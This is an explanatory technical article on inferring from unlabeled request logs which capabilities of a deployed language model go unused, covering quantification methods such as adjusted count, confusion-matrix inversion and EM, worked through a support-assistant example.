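# Inferring which capabilities a deployed model's traffic uses, from unlabeled requests

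## What it means for a deployment to use a capability

A general-purpose language model can write code, translate, summarize, tutor and do much else, but most organizations that deploy one want only a few of these capabilities. They usually keep a log of the text of requests, which aren't labeled by task. Can an organization work out from such a log which of the model's capabilities its users never use?

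Estimating how common each category is in a collection of unlabeled items is a closely related problem, and statisticians have methods for it, known as class-prior estimation, prevalence estimation or quantification. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits epidemiologists with a forerunner of its estimator in 1966. These methods can often put an upper limit on a capability's share of the traffic in a request log, such as five requests in a thousand. They can support the claim that a deployment never uses the capability only under assumptions about what requests of each kind look like, and the traffic alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

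Suppose a software company runs a support assistant on a general-purpose model. The assistant receives 10,000 requests a month, and the company sorts them into three capability classes, meaning the kinds of request it wants to count: product questions, document summaries and writing code. As far as the company knows, nobody asks for code, but it wants to be surer before acting on that belief.

### Three meanings of "unused"

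Saying that code is unused could mean that its true share is zero. A class's share is the fraction of live traffic (the unlabeled requests the deployment receives) that belongs to it, and a class on the list with a true share of zero is an absent class. Calling a class absent is a claim about the habits of all customers, so it covers requests they have not sent yet.

A weaker claim is that the share of requests using the capability is below a tolerance, the level the company has agreed to treat as unused. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the company could call code unused even if it received ten code requests a month. Whether that is sensible depends on how serious the consequences of a single code request could be.

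The company may instead mean only that nobody asked for code in the period it logged, which is a fairly weak claim about the past. If one request in 20,000 is for code and requests arrive independently, a month of 10,000 requests has about a 61 percent chance of containing none for code. The company could therefore read every message that month, find no code, and still be wrong about the share of requests that are for code.

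Traffic can also change abruptly. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealership's website noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT and asked it for a Python script to test how general it was, as Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* recounts. The chatbot wrote one. Screenshots spread, and the vendor, Fullpath, counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over one weekend, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. Not all of those were requests for code. Fullpath reasonably called the episode "not normal shopper behavior", and there would have been little warning of it in a log of normal shoppers' requests.

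### What the model can do, what users ask, what the deployment needs

A request log can help show which capabilities a deployment uses, but not which ones the model has. What the model can do depends on its weights and hardly at all on who is using it. The support assistant, for example, is no worse at writing code if nobody asks it for any. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) points out that the usual controls (safety training, output filtering and steering of the model's internal activations) leave a capability in the base model, where some prompts can still bring it out.

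The company decides what the deployment needs, and users may ask for things the company doesn't want to provide. In March 2026, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* described a restaurant chain's support agent answering coding questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later reported that developers had connected the same agent to a coding tool to get free computation. A log from those weeks would have shown a substantial share of coding requests, though the deployment didn't need to answer any of them. A deployment can also need a capability that is missing from the log, which is easier to overlook. If customers want summaries of the new license terms every January, a log from June can contain no summaries, and a company that removed the capability in July wouldn't discover the problem until January.

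The word "capability" can mean a kind of request, like the classes in the example, or a skill the model uses to answer one, and a single request may draw on several skills. *RouteAlign* (2026), which matches tasks to suitable models, gives each task ten weights that sum to one, spread over abilities such as following instructions, domain knowledge and reasoning. A product question about the company's programming interface may require the model to read code even though the customer hasn't asked it to write any. So even if the "writing code" class is empty because nobody requests code, removing the model's knowledge of code could make its other answers worse.

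With those limits, a company can use the result in three ways. First, it can restrict the assistant to its intended tasks. Ian Jacobs, an Opus Research analyst quoted by CX Foundation, advises enforcing that restriction in the product and not just in the prompt. Second, it can apply least privilege, the security principle of granting only the access a task needs, which Rauba and colleagues say deployed language models almost never follow. Third, it can treat requests in a previously absent class as an alarm, since a sudden run of coding requests, for example, may mean that somebody has found a new use for the assistant.

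### Why the requests carry no labels

People could read the log instead, but at large volumes they can read only a small fraction of it. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the company T-Tech that handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. To learn how responses on the platform were failing, three annotators reviewed 2,500 of them, fewer than one for every 40,000 requests the model now handles in a month. The annotators did not agree especially well, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judging types of failure is probably harder than recognizing a request for code, but human labels contain some errors in either task.

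The support assistant is smaller, with 10,000 requests a month. At thirty seconds each, one person could label them all in about 83 hours, which is a lot of time for a routine check but feasible. Privacy may be the bigger obstacle, because customers paste contracts and invoices into the chat, and the company may have promised that its staff will not read them.

Some capabilities can be counted without reading the requests, because using them leaves a trace that software can detect. T-Tech used a simple text-pattern search to count requests that involve tool calls, in which the model invokes outside software, and found that they made up 11.8 percent of traffic in one sample and 11.9 percent in another. The statistical problem concerns capabilities that can be identified only from the meaning of a request.

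### Counting with an imperfect classifier

For these the company needs a classifier, a program that reads a request and assigns it to a class. The classifier is now often another language model. Where human annotators had reached a consensus, T-Tech's classifier matched it on 90.6 to 99.6 percent of requests, depending on the task. Results vary with the model used. In a test on 40 messages in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one model reached 89.7 percent accuracy and another reached 97.1 percent with the same written descriptions of user intents.

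Overall accuracy is the wrong number for this purpose, because it does not show where the errors go. To find that out, the company runs the classifier on a reference set, a collection of requests whose classes it already knows, and tabulates the answers in a confusion matrix. Suppose the reference set holds 500 requests of each class and the results are these:

| True class | Classified as product question | Classified as summary | Classified as code |
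|---|---|---|---|
| Product question | 480 | 10 | 10 |
| Document summary | 15 | 475 | 10 |
| Writing code | 40 | 10 | 450 |

The classifier flags 450 of the 500 code requests as code, a recall of 90 percent. It also wrongly flags 20 of the 1,000 other requests as code, a false positive rate of 2 percent. By most standards, this is a good classifier.

A month of live traffic might contain 7,000 product questions, 3,000 summaries and no requests for code. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of these, the company sees about 200 apparent requests for code, none of them real. If 100 of the 10,000 requests had been for code, the company would have seen about 288 flags, 90 correct and 198 false.

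Damke and Hüllermeier (2026) explain in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* that a raw count of flags is right only when the number of false positives equals the number of class members the classifier missed. When a class is absent, there are no members to miss, so every error raises the count. Simple counting will therefore almost never return zero for a capability that nobody uses, and the company has to correct the count for the classifier's known error rates.

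### Label shift and covariate shift

That correction applies error rates measured on the reference set to live traffic, which is valid only if the two are alike in some respect. Lipton and colleagues call the task "impossible" without an assumption about what the two sets of data have in common. Most of this literature assumes label shift, also known as prior probability shift.

Each request has text x and class y. Then p(y) is the share of requests in each class, and p(x|y) is the distribution of texts within a class, such as the ways people phrase requests for code. Under label shift, p(y) may differ between the reference set and live traffic, but p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays when 0.1 percent of patients had the disease. If it suddenly flags 5 percent of patients in January, and pneumonia still looks the same on an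 X-ray, then pneumonia has become more common.

The support assistant's class shares differ between the reference set and live traffic because the company put equal numbers of each class into the reference set, but customers send some classes far more often than others. Label shift holds if the 7,000 live product questions resemble the 500 in the reference set, and the same is true of every other class in the traffic.

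The alternative assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of texts, p(x), can change while p(y|x), the probability that a given text belongs to a given class, stays fixed. This would hold if, for example, the company launched an invoicing feature and messages about invoices became several times as common, but any particular message was as likely as before to be a request for code.

The same traffic can be compatible with no code requests under label shift, yet have to include some under covariate shift. For example, some customers who write "export last month's invoices to a spreadsheet" want to know where the button is, and others want a script. Suppose 10 of the 500 product questions in the reference set are worded this way, and 50 of the 500 code requests. Five in six of these messages are then requests for code, so a sensible classifier will flag them all. The company finds 140 of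 them in a month of live traffic. Under label shift, 2 percent of product questions are still worded this way, so 7,000 product questions would produce all 140 without any code requests. Under covariate shift, five in six of these messages must still be requests for code, which is about 117 a month.

There is a decent argument that label shift suits this traffic better. Lipton and colleagues, citing earlier work by Schölkopf and others, connect it with cases in which the class causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. Similarly, a customer generally wants something first and then writes a message to get it. But customers may not phrase their requests as the reference set does. If the company's engineers wrote the sample code requests, real ones may look quite different. This violation of the label shift assumption is known as within-class drift. Classes can also change their meaning,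 which Damke and Hüllermeier call concept shift. If a company decides that spreadsheet formulas count as code, its usage numbers will change even if customers send the same requests.

Assuming label shift also lets the company work with three counts instead of 10,000 messages. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, observes that if label shift holds for the full texts, it also holds when each text is reduced to the classifier's one-word answer. The rates in each row of the confusion matrix then carry over to live traffic. Covariate shift generally does not hold after that reduction, and Tasche constructs an example in which estimates from the reduced data miss the true share. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, names two dominant approaches to estimating shares under label shift: one uses the confusion matrix, and the other repeatedly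 re-estimates the shares.

The company can't check the assumption from the flag count alone. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, a month without code requests would produce 200 code flags. A month with 100 code requests could produce the same number if customers phrased their other requests a little more clearly than those in the reference set, lowering the false positive rate to 1.1 percent. In that case, 90 flags would be correct and 110 would be false. To tell the two months apart, the company needs labels on some of its live requests or a good reason to believe that the 2 percent rate still holds.

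## Defining the capabilities to count and collecting labeled examples

A company needs a list of capabilities to look for before it can find out which ones its traffic never uses. Some need no inference, as T-Tech's count of tool calls illustrates. The support company can look up exactly how often the assistant used its refund tool or a permission, such as the right to read a customer's file. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an "observe-only" mode for agents (models that act through tools), which records permission requests that don't fit the agent's task.

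Such records show what the model did, which may not be what users wanted. If customers keep asking for refunds and the assistant sends them to a web form, the refund tool will have no calls. Much of a model's work also appears only in the text of its replies, and counting the requests for that work takes a classifier. For example, the support assistant may have written scripts in its replies every day without ever calling a tool for running code.

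### Drawing up the list

The company could use an existing list. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The Index matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET has several levels of detail, from 41 general work activities to about 20,000 tasks (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*). In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 of these tasks in a November 2025 sample from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Ten of them accounted for 24 percent of conversations.

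O*NET was not drawn from Claude's traffic, so a class can turn out to be empty, and most of the 20,000 did. O*NET describes paid work, but Anthropic (2026) classed 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 as personal. A shared catalogue also doesn't guarantee similar results. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared task-level AI use in a survey with measures based on chat logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and found that every pairwise correlation was below 0.4. Real differences between the users probably explain some of the disagreement. A task that is missing from one service's traffic may be common in another's.

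The company could instead derive the categories from the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, now called Anthropic Insights. For each conversation, a model answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, the system arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

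To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chat transcripts on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The guessing rate implies about twenty categories, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on the thousands of finer clusters. The 94 percent is also an average, so accuracy on a rare category could be poor.

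More basically, clustering can't identify absent classes, because every cluster contains conversations. It is better suited to discovering kinds of request that the company had not thought of. Once the company has added those to its list, it can keep the list fixed and count later traffic with a classifier. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also recommends classifiers with set categories for measuring how common something is, because two clustering runs on the same data produce different clusters.

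A list of capabilities can also start from the controls the company already has. Noyan defines 15 permissions, each meant to correspond to a credential or safeguard that a company could deploy, and provides 600 artificial workplace requests labeled with the minimum permissions each one needs. One pass generated the requests and another labeled them, to avoid circularity. A human review of 60 records gave an agreement of 0.967 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Noyan reports this figure after adjudication, when reviewers have settled their disagreements, which makes it less impressive. The sample is also small, so a permission that one request in twenty needs would appear in only about three records.

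A permission list lets the company withdraw any permission that no request needs, such as permission to send email. But the list would leave out translating, summarizing and writing a script in a reply, because they need no permission. The support company should probably begin with the decisions it could make, such as blocking requests for code, and then use clusters and an outside catalogue to find capabilities it has missed.

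### Why a task can look absent

A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues rated the O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as one that a language model alone could make at least twice as fast. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) agree with the rating but add, "We have not observed Claude performing this task." This absence could have several explanations.

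The simplest explanation is that nobody asks. Massenkoff and McCrory list reasons why people may be slow to use AI for feasible tasks, including legal constraints, the need for particular software and steps that require human verification. All of these plausibly apply to prescriptions, but some are likely to last longer than others. A legal barrier may remain for years, while the next update could add a missing software connection, and requests might then arrive in large numbers.

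The model may also refuse some requests. Whether these count depends on the question put to the classifier. Clio's question was what task the model "is being asked to perform", which would include refused requests, while a count of tasks that Claude performed would exclude them. A company that wants to measure demand should label what the user asked for, whether or not the model did it.

Classifier error could also explain a zero count. False positives usually push a raw count above zero, but a classifier choosing among 20,000 tasks, many of them alike, can also assign every request in a rare class to other classes. For example, it might label a doctor's message to a pharmacy as business correspondence. Massenkoff and McCrory split the counts between O*NET tasks that are very similar in meaning, which helps only if the classifier chose one of the similar tasks. Some requests may also never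 reach the classifier. The Index samples Claude.ai and traffic sent directly to Anthropic's API, so it would miss a pharmacy system that reached Claude through another company.

Finally, the sample may contain too few of the requests to report. To protect privacy, Appel and colleagues analyze only tasks with at least 15 observations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about authorizing refills. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten of them, with a 92 percent chance that the task would fall below 15 and be left out of the analysis. On a service with ten million conversations a day, about 100 a day would be about this task, even though it looks absent. Massenkoff and McCrory also apply a minimum, and they give 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, "zero coverage" because their tasks appeared too rarely to meet it.

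The figure of 15 dates from January 2026 and may no longer apply. According to Anthropic's appendix, published in August, the system drops any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or accounts and merges some small clusters with others. The appendix doesn't specify either minimum, but Anthropic writes that it plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies, after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

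Published data may not distinguish suppression from other problems. In the Index's 2025 data, the label "not_classified" covers both data that Anthropic filtered out for privacy and data that it could not classify, according to documentation reposted by Baselight. Readers can sometimes work out part of what is missing by subtraction. The appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 percent of users showed low frustration and 29 percent medium, which leaves one user with high frustration. Similarly, if each conversation gets exactly one class and the published classes add up to 99.8 percent, no suppressed class can have a share above 0.2 percent. That limit would be enough for a company with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, provided the classifier is accurate.

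A company that analyzes its own log can avoid the problem. If it uses a tool like Clio so that its staff don't have to read messages, it should have the tool report a small class as "fewer than 15" rather than omit it.

### How fine the classes should be

Finer classes require more labeling. At 500 labeled examples per class, the 41 general activities in O*NET would take 20,500 examples, and its 20,000 tasks would take ten million. Very coarse classes need fewer labeled examples but are seldom empty, since almost any request to a software company's assistant involves computers in some way. A class is a reasonable size if the company would treat every request in it alike. A company that would block scripts but allow spreadsheet formulas needs a separate class for each.

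A longer list of classes isn't always harder to apply. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sorted conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into nine user intents, such as summarization, and thirty subject areas, such as law and politics. Their instructions to the classifier closely followed earlier ones, for which GPT-4 had agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.57 on intents and 0.70 on subject areas. The classifier did better with thirty classes than with nine, perhaps because a conversation's subject is easier to identify than what the user wants from it. Capability classes are usually more like intents, which were harder to classify.

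The company also has to decide what counts as one item. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic notes that the Index labels these as distinct tasks, so one programming job can add many items to the count. Counting whole conversations can instead miss some uses. Anthropic's system assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although the appendix estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If a customer asks six product questions and then requests a script, a single label for the conversation will probably be "product question", and the script request won't be counted. Counting each message is safer for the support assistant.

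### Requests that use several capabilities

A single message can ask for two things, such as a summary of a contract and an explanation of how to upload it. A classifier that had to choose one capability would miss the other, so asking a separate yes/no question about each capability is better. For capability k, let z_k equal 1 if a request uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The share of requests that use capability k is then π_k = P(z_k = 1), and the shares need not sum to one.

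Suppose that 7,200 of 10,000 requests include a product question, 3,000 include a summarization task and 200 include both. The shares are 72 percent and 30 percent, which add up to 102 percent because each request uses an average of 1.02 listed capabilities. Each capability needs its own recall and false positive rate, and the company cannot find a missing share by subtracting the others from 100 percent.

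Yes/no questions have a less obvious drawback. They group together all requests that are not for code, and the mix within that group can change. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of product questions and 4 percent of summaries as code. In a reference set with equal numbers of each, its false positive rate is 2.5 percent. In live traffic with seven product questions for every three summaries, the rate is 1.9 percent. In 10,000 such requests, the company would expect 250 false flags but get 190. If 68 of the 10,000 were instead requests for code, a classifier with 90 percent recall would flag about 250 in total, and the company would conclude that none were for code.

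This can happen even if the wording of product questions and summaries stays the same. To prevent it, the company can measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of request, or make the mix of non-code examples in the reference set match live traffic.

### Everything else, and skills that every request needs

Some messages fit no class on the list. A support assistant, for example, will receive many that say only "thanks" or "hi". Anthropic warns in its appendix that Claude will answer a compulsory question even when the conversation contains little or no evidence for an answer, and recommends offering an "n/a" option. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic classifies conversations by their main output, using more than 30 categories, and reports that 7 percent of conversations produced no such output.

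The company therefore needs a class for everything else, with labeled examples. Without one, the classifier will assign any new kind of request to whichever listed class it most resembles. This class will change as customers find new uses for the assistant, so somebody should look through its requests from time to time, or cluster them and read summaries of the clusters.

Other capabilities are too common to belong on the list. Almost every request requires the model to follow instructions, and many require some reasoning. The company would struggle to collect clear examples of requests that need neither, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate, and the share would never be close to zero. The ten weights that RouteAlign gives each task describe such skills better. If the company cares about some part of reasoning, it can count a recognizable kind of request, such as requests to solve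 mathematical problems.

### Where labeled examples come from

Every class on the list needs labeled examples, including the classes the company expects to be empty. If nobody has asked the support assistant for code, its past logs contain no code requests with which to measure recall, so those examples have to come from somewhere else. The logs can still supply negative examples. Once somebody has checked that a sample of past messages contains no code requests, the company can use it to measure the false positive rate on its own customers' wording.

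The sample of past messages should cover more than a week or two, because the mix of requests changes over the year. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Conversations about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An accounting software company that collected its reference set in May would have few tax questions and might not notice that its classifier often mislabels them.

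The easiest source of examples for the missing class is benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, because their problems are already sorted by task. But benchmark problems are usually written so that a program can score the answers, so a coding problem tends to specify the inputs and the expected output. A customer is more likely to write "can you make something that pulls last month's invoices", perhaps after three messages about a password. This difference is a form of within-class drift, and because of it a classifier could recognize nearly every benchmark problem and still miss many messages like the customer's.

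A model can also write artificial requests to order, as one did for Noyan's dataset, but they may be more polished than real ones. In the June edition of the Index, Claude's responses took about one more year of education to understand, on average, than users' prompts, and the gap was 1.7 years when users wanted an app or website. Anthropic suggests that this is partly a matter of style, since prompts are often terse and informal and Claude tends to reply in polished prose. A model instructed to imitate customers may come closer, but the company should compare its output with real messages. Artificial requests can also be too tidy in content, because their writer can adjust them to fit a policy, which real employees don't do. Noyan revised the dataset and the company policy behind it together, which reduced the violations of permission limits from 46 to 3.

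Requests from other deployments are useful because real users wrote them. The best-known public collection is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and concluded that it does not represent typical users, because it contains too many highly proficient "power users" and, in its later months, many prompts written from identical templates, as if by software. By contrast, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes public datasets as skewed toward casual use. Both could be right, since Copilot's users in 2024 may have been more casual than Claude's are now.

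Under label shift, WildChat's class shares can differ from those of the company's own traffic without causing harm, but there is reason to doubt that label shift holds here. On Copilot, people who used the service on more days wrote linguistically more complex messages, so a collection with too many frequent users may contain unusually complex examples of every class. A public collection may also lack a class altogether. Requests for help navigating to a website made up 5.3 percent of Copilot tasks at the start of the study, but WildChat users almost never made them.

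Logs from another company's support assistant would be a closer match, if that company were willing to share them. Otherwise, the support company could ask employees outside the engineering team to write the requests they would send as customers. It will probably end up with examples from several sources, so it should record the source of each example and measure recall separately for each source. If the classifier finds 98 percent of benchmark coding problems but only 75 percent of the coding requests employees wrote, the company should expect recall of 75 percent or less on its own traffic.

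## Estimating how much of the traffic uses each capability

The company now has the classifier's error rates on the reference set and its answers on live traffic. An estimator combines them to estimate each class's share of the traffic. Estimators range from one line of arithmetic to lengthy simulations. The good ones tend to give similar results for common classes but differ more on a class that nobody uses.

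Suppose the company has switched to a cheaper classifier since the first example. The new one recognizes code as well as the old one did, but it confuses product questions with summaries more often:

| True class | Classified as product question | Classified as summary | Classified as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product question | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Document summary | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Writing code | 5% | 5% | 90% |

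Live traffic is still 70 percent product questions and 30 percent summaries, with no code. The simplest estimator counts the classifier's answers, which gives 0.90 × 70 + 0.10 × 30 = 66 percent product questions, 32 percent summaries and 2 percent code. As before, that 2 percent is 200 requests a month wrongly labeled as code.

### Correcting a single count

To correct the figure for code, the company can treat all other requests as one class. The flags then consist of correct ones and false ones:

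flag rate = recall × share + false positive rate × (1 − share)

Solving for the share gives

share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Medical statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, and machine-learning researchers call it adjusted count. With 200 flags in 10,000 requests, the company correctly gets (0.02 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0. With the 288 flags it would expect from a month with 100 code requests, it correctly gets 1 percent.

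Even if the false positive rate is exactly 2 percent, the number of false flags in a month without code varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about 14, and it falls below 200 in roughly half of such months. A month with 190 flags gives an estimate of −0.11 percent, or −11 code requests. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace any estimate below zero with zero.

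A reported zero is only weak evidence that a month had no code requests. The company would report exactly zero in about half of the months without code requests, but also in more than a quarter of the months with ten. Over many months without code requests, its estimates would average about six, because replacing negative estimates with zero removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. The company should therefore record the original estimate as well. An original estimate far below zero is also a sign that one of the error rates is wrong.

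If the classifier gives each request a score, the company can choose how high the score must be for a request to count as code. One rule that Schumacher and colleagues tested is to pick the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate, which makes the denominator as large as possible. This can be the wrong choice for a class that may be absent. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall from 90 to 60 percent and the false positive rate from 2 to 0.1 percent. The gap shrinks from 0.88 to about 0.60, so a company following the rule would reject the stricter threshold. Yet in a month without code, the stricter threshold lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from about 16 requests to about 5, because all the noise comes from false flags, which are now much rarer.

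The company could also label some live requests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this option for language models that grade other models' answers. It compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference, which takes the flag rate on unlabeled items and subtracts the classifier's average error on a labeled sample. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. This method requires the labeled sample to be a random draw from the same traffic, but it does not assume label shift or need an estimate of recall.

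A refined version of prediction-powered inference includes a weight for how much the estimate relies on the classifier. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best weight, which is zero when the true share is zero. The estimate is then the fraction of code requests in the labeled sample, and the classifier's answers on the other 10,000 messages do not improve it. The method is therefore least useful for the classes the company most wants to rule out.

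### Solving for all the classes together

The two-class correction uses one false positive rate for every request that isn't for code. In the earlier example, where the live mix differed from the reference set, this could leave 68 real code requests out of the estimate. Matrix inversion prevents this by using a separate rate for each class.

Let a, b and c be the live shares of product questions, summaries and code. Each possible answer gives one equation:

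0.90a + 0.10b + 0.05c = 0.66 (classified as product question)

0.08a + 0.88b + 0.05c = 0.32 (classified as summary)

0.02a + 0.02b + 0.90c = 0.02 (classified as code)

Since the shares add up to one, the equation for code becomes 0.02 + 0.88c = 0.02, so c is zero. The equation for product questions is then 0.10 + 0.80a = 0.66, which gives a = 0.70 and leaves b = 0.30, and all three shares are correct.

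For any number of classes, let μ be the list of answer frequencies in live traffic, π the list of true shares, and M the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of answer i for a request of class j. Then μ = Mπ, so π = M⁻¹μ. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's answers, not its inner workings. They work with the ratio w of each class's live share to its share of the reference set, which for code is zero. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as both datasets grow, even if the classifier is biased. The proof requires that label shift holds, the reference set covers every class in the traffic, and the matrix has an inverse.

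Inversion can also return negative shares. If the live answers were 65.5 percent product questions, 32.6 percent summaries and 1.9 percent code, the solution would be 69.4, 30.7 and −0.1 percent. Constrained least squares avoids this by considering only shares that are non-negative and add up to one, and choosing those that best reproduce the observed answers. Here it estimates the code share as zero, but as with the two-class correction, a month with a few code requests could give the same result.

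The less clearly a classifier separates the classes, the more inversion magnifies chance variation. Lipton and colleagues show that, with n reference examples, m live requests and k classes, the total squared error in the ratios is very likely to be below

(C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here C is a constant, ‖w‖ is the length of the list of ratios, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how well the classifier tells apart the classes it confuses most. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes, σ is zero and the matrix can't be inverted. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the smallest share in the reference set, which is 0.33 in the example. The company's classifier comes close, at about 0.27. If σ were half as large, the bound would be four times as high.

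### Regularized inversion

With few labeled examples, the estimated matrix can come close to having no inverse, and the estimates can then be wildly wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address this by penalizing large departures from the reference shares. They write θ = w − 1 for the shift in each class's ratio and choose the θ that minimizes

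‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where Ĉ is the confusion matrix estimated from the reference set, with entries that are fractions of the whole set, and b̂ is the difference between the answer frequencies in live traffic and in the reference set. Δ reflects the likely error in Ĉ. They then set w = 1 + λθ, with λ between zero and one.

If θ is zero, every class keeps its reference share, so the penalty pulls the estimates toward the reference shares. This makes absent classes harder to detect. The company deliberately put code in the reference set, where it makes up a third of the examples, and any pull toward that third makes code look used even if live traffic contains none.

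The strength of the pull depends on the data. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues do not square the two terms, because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much. As a result, the penalty has no effect as long as Δ is smaller than the matrix's smallest singular value. In the example that value is about 0.27, while a matrix estimated from 1,500 examples is probably off by only a few hundredths, so the penalty may well leave the zero unchanged.

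The factor λ has a more direct effect. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues suggest setting it to one when there are enough live requests and to zero otherwise. At zero, the estimate is just the reference shares, so a third of the traffic appears to be code. Even at 0.95, an estimate that would otherwise be zero becomes 0.05 × 33.3 = 1.7 percent, or 167 requests a month. The method was designed to improve classifiers when data are scarce, and caution about large shifts is sensible for that purpose.

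### Maximum likelihood

The methods above mostly use the classifier's final answers. A classifier that also gives probabilities supplies more information, since a message with a 51 percent probability of being code is weaker evidence than one with 99 percent. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities to find the shares under which the observed messages would have been most likely. In the notation of Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, it chooses the non-negative ratios w that maximize the average of

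log Σ_k w_k f_k(x)

over the live messages, where f_k(x) is the classifier's probability that message x belongs to class k. The ratios must correspond to shares that add up to one.

The standard way to find the maximum is expectation-maximization (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002. It begins with a guess, usually the reference shares, and repeats two steps. In the E-step, it adjusts each message's probabilities to the current shares:

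p_new(k|x) = (π_k / r_k) f_k(x) / Σ_j (π_j / r_j) f_j(x)

where π_k is the current estimate of the share and r_k is the reference share. In the M-step, it averages the adjusted probabilities over all messages, and the averages become the new shares. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, meaning that it has no lesser peaks on which the procedure could get stuck.

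The company can run EM on its example by deriving the probabilities from the confusion matrix. With equal numbers of each class in the reference set, a message classified as code has a 95.7 percent probability of being code. That probability is 4.8 percent for a message classified as a product question and 5.0 percent for one classified as a summary. The first round averages these probabilities over the live traffic, which gives an estimate of 6.6 percent for code. This is worse than counting, because the probabilities are still calculated as if a third of all messages were for code. The second round gives 2.2 percent and the third 1.2 percent. The estimate falls to about 0.3 percent after ten rounds and to about 0.03 percent, or three requests a month, after a hundred.

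The estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero, because each round multiplies the current share by a positive number. The decline also slows, because here the multiplier approaches one as the share shrinks. A program that stopped once no share moved by more than 0.0001 would put code at about 0.16 percent, or 16 requests a month. If the classifier had flagged 1.9 percent of messages instead of 2 percent, the estimate would fall faster, by about 4.5 percent a round near the end, but it would still be positive.

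A share that starts at zero, however, stays at zero. If the company set code's starting share to zero because it believed that nobody asked for code, EM would return zero no matter what the traffic contained. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for adapting image classifiers to new data, avoids this by adding a small constant c to every class's count. With N items and K classes, the share becomes (n_k + c) / (N + Kc), where n_k is the class's current count. An absent class therefore gets a share of about c / (N + Kc) and can reappear later. With c = 0.5, three classes and 10,000 messages, that share is only 0.005 percent. But with the 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the added constants would total 10,000, as many as the messages, and would account for half of the estimated traffic.

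### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

EM depends on calibrated probabilities. Of all reference messages given a 5 percent probability of being code, about 5 percent should be code. Many classifiers are overconfident. Suppose the company's classifier makes the same errors as before but reports 99.9 percent confidence in every answer. EM then treats nearly every flag as correct and estimates code at just under 2 percent of traffic, about the same as the raw count.

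Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood approaches the true shares if the classifier is calibrated for all classes together and its confusion matrix is invertible. In a two-class example, they find that the error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. A class that makes up a third of the reference set but none of the traffic has undergone a large shift, so miscalibration is especially harmful for absent classes.

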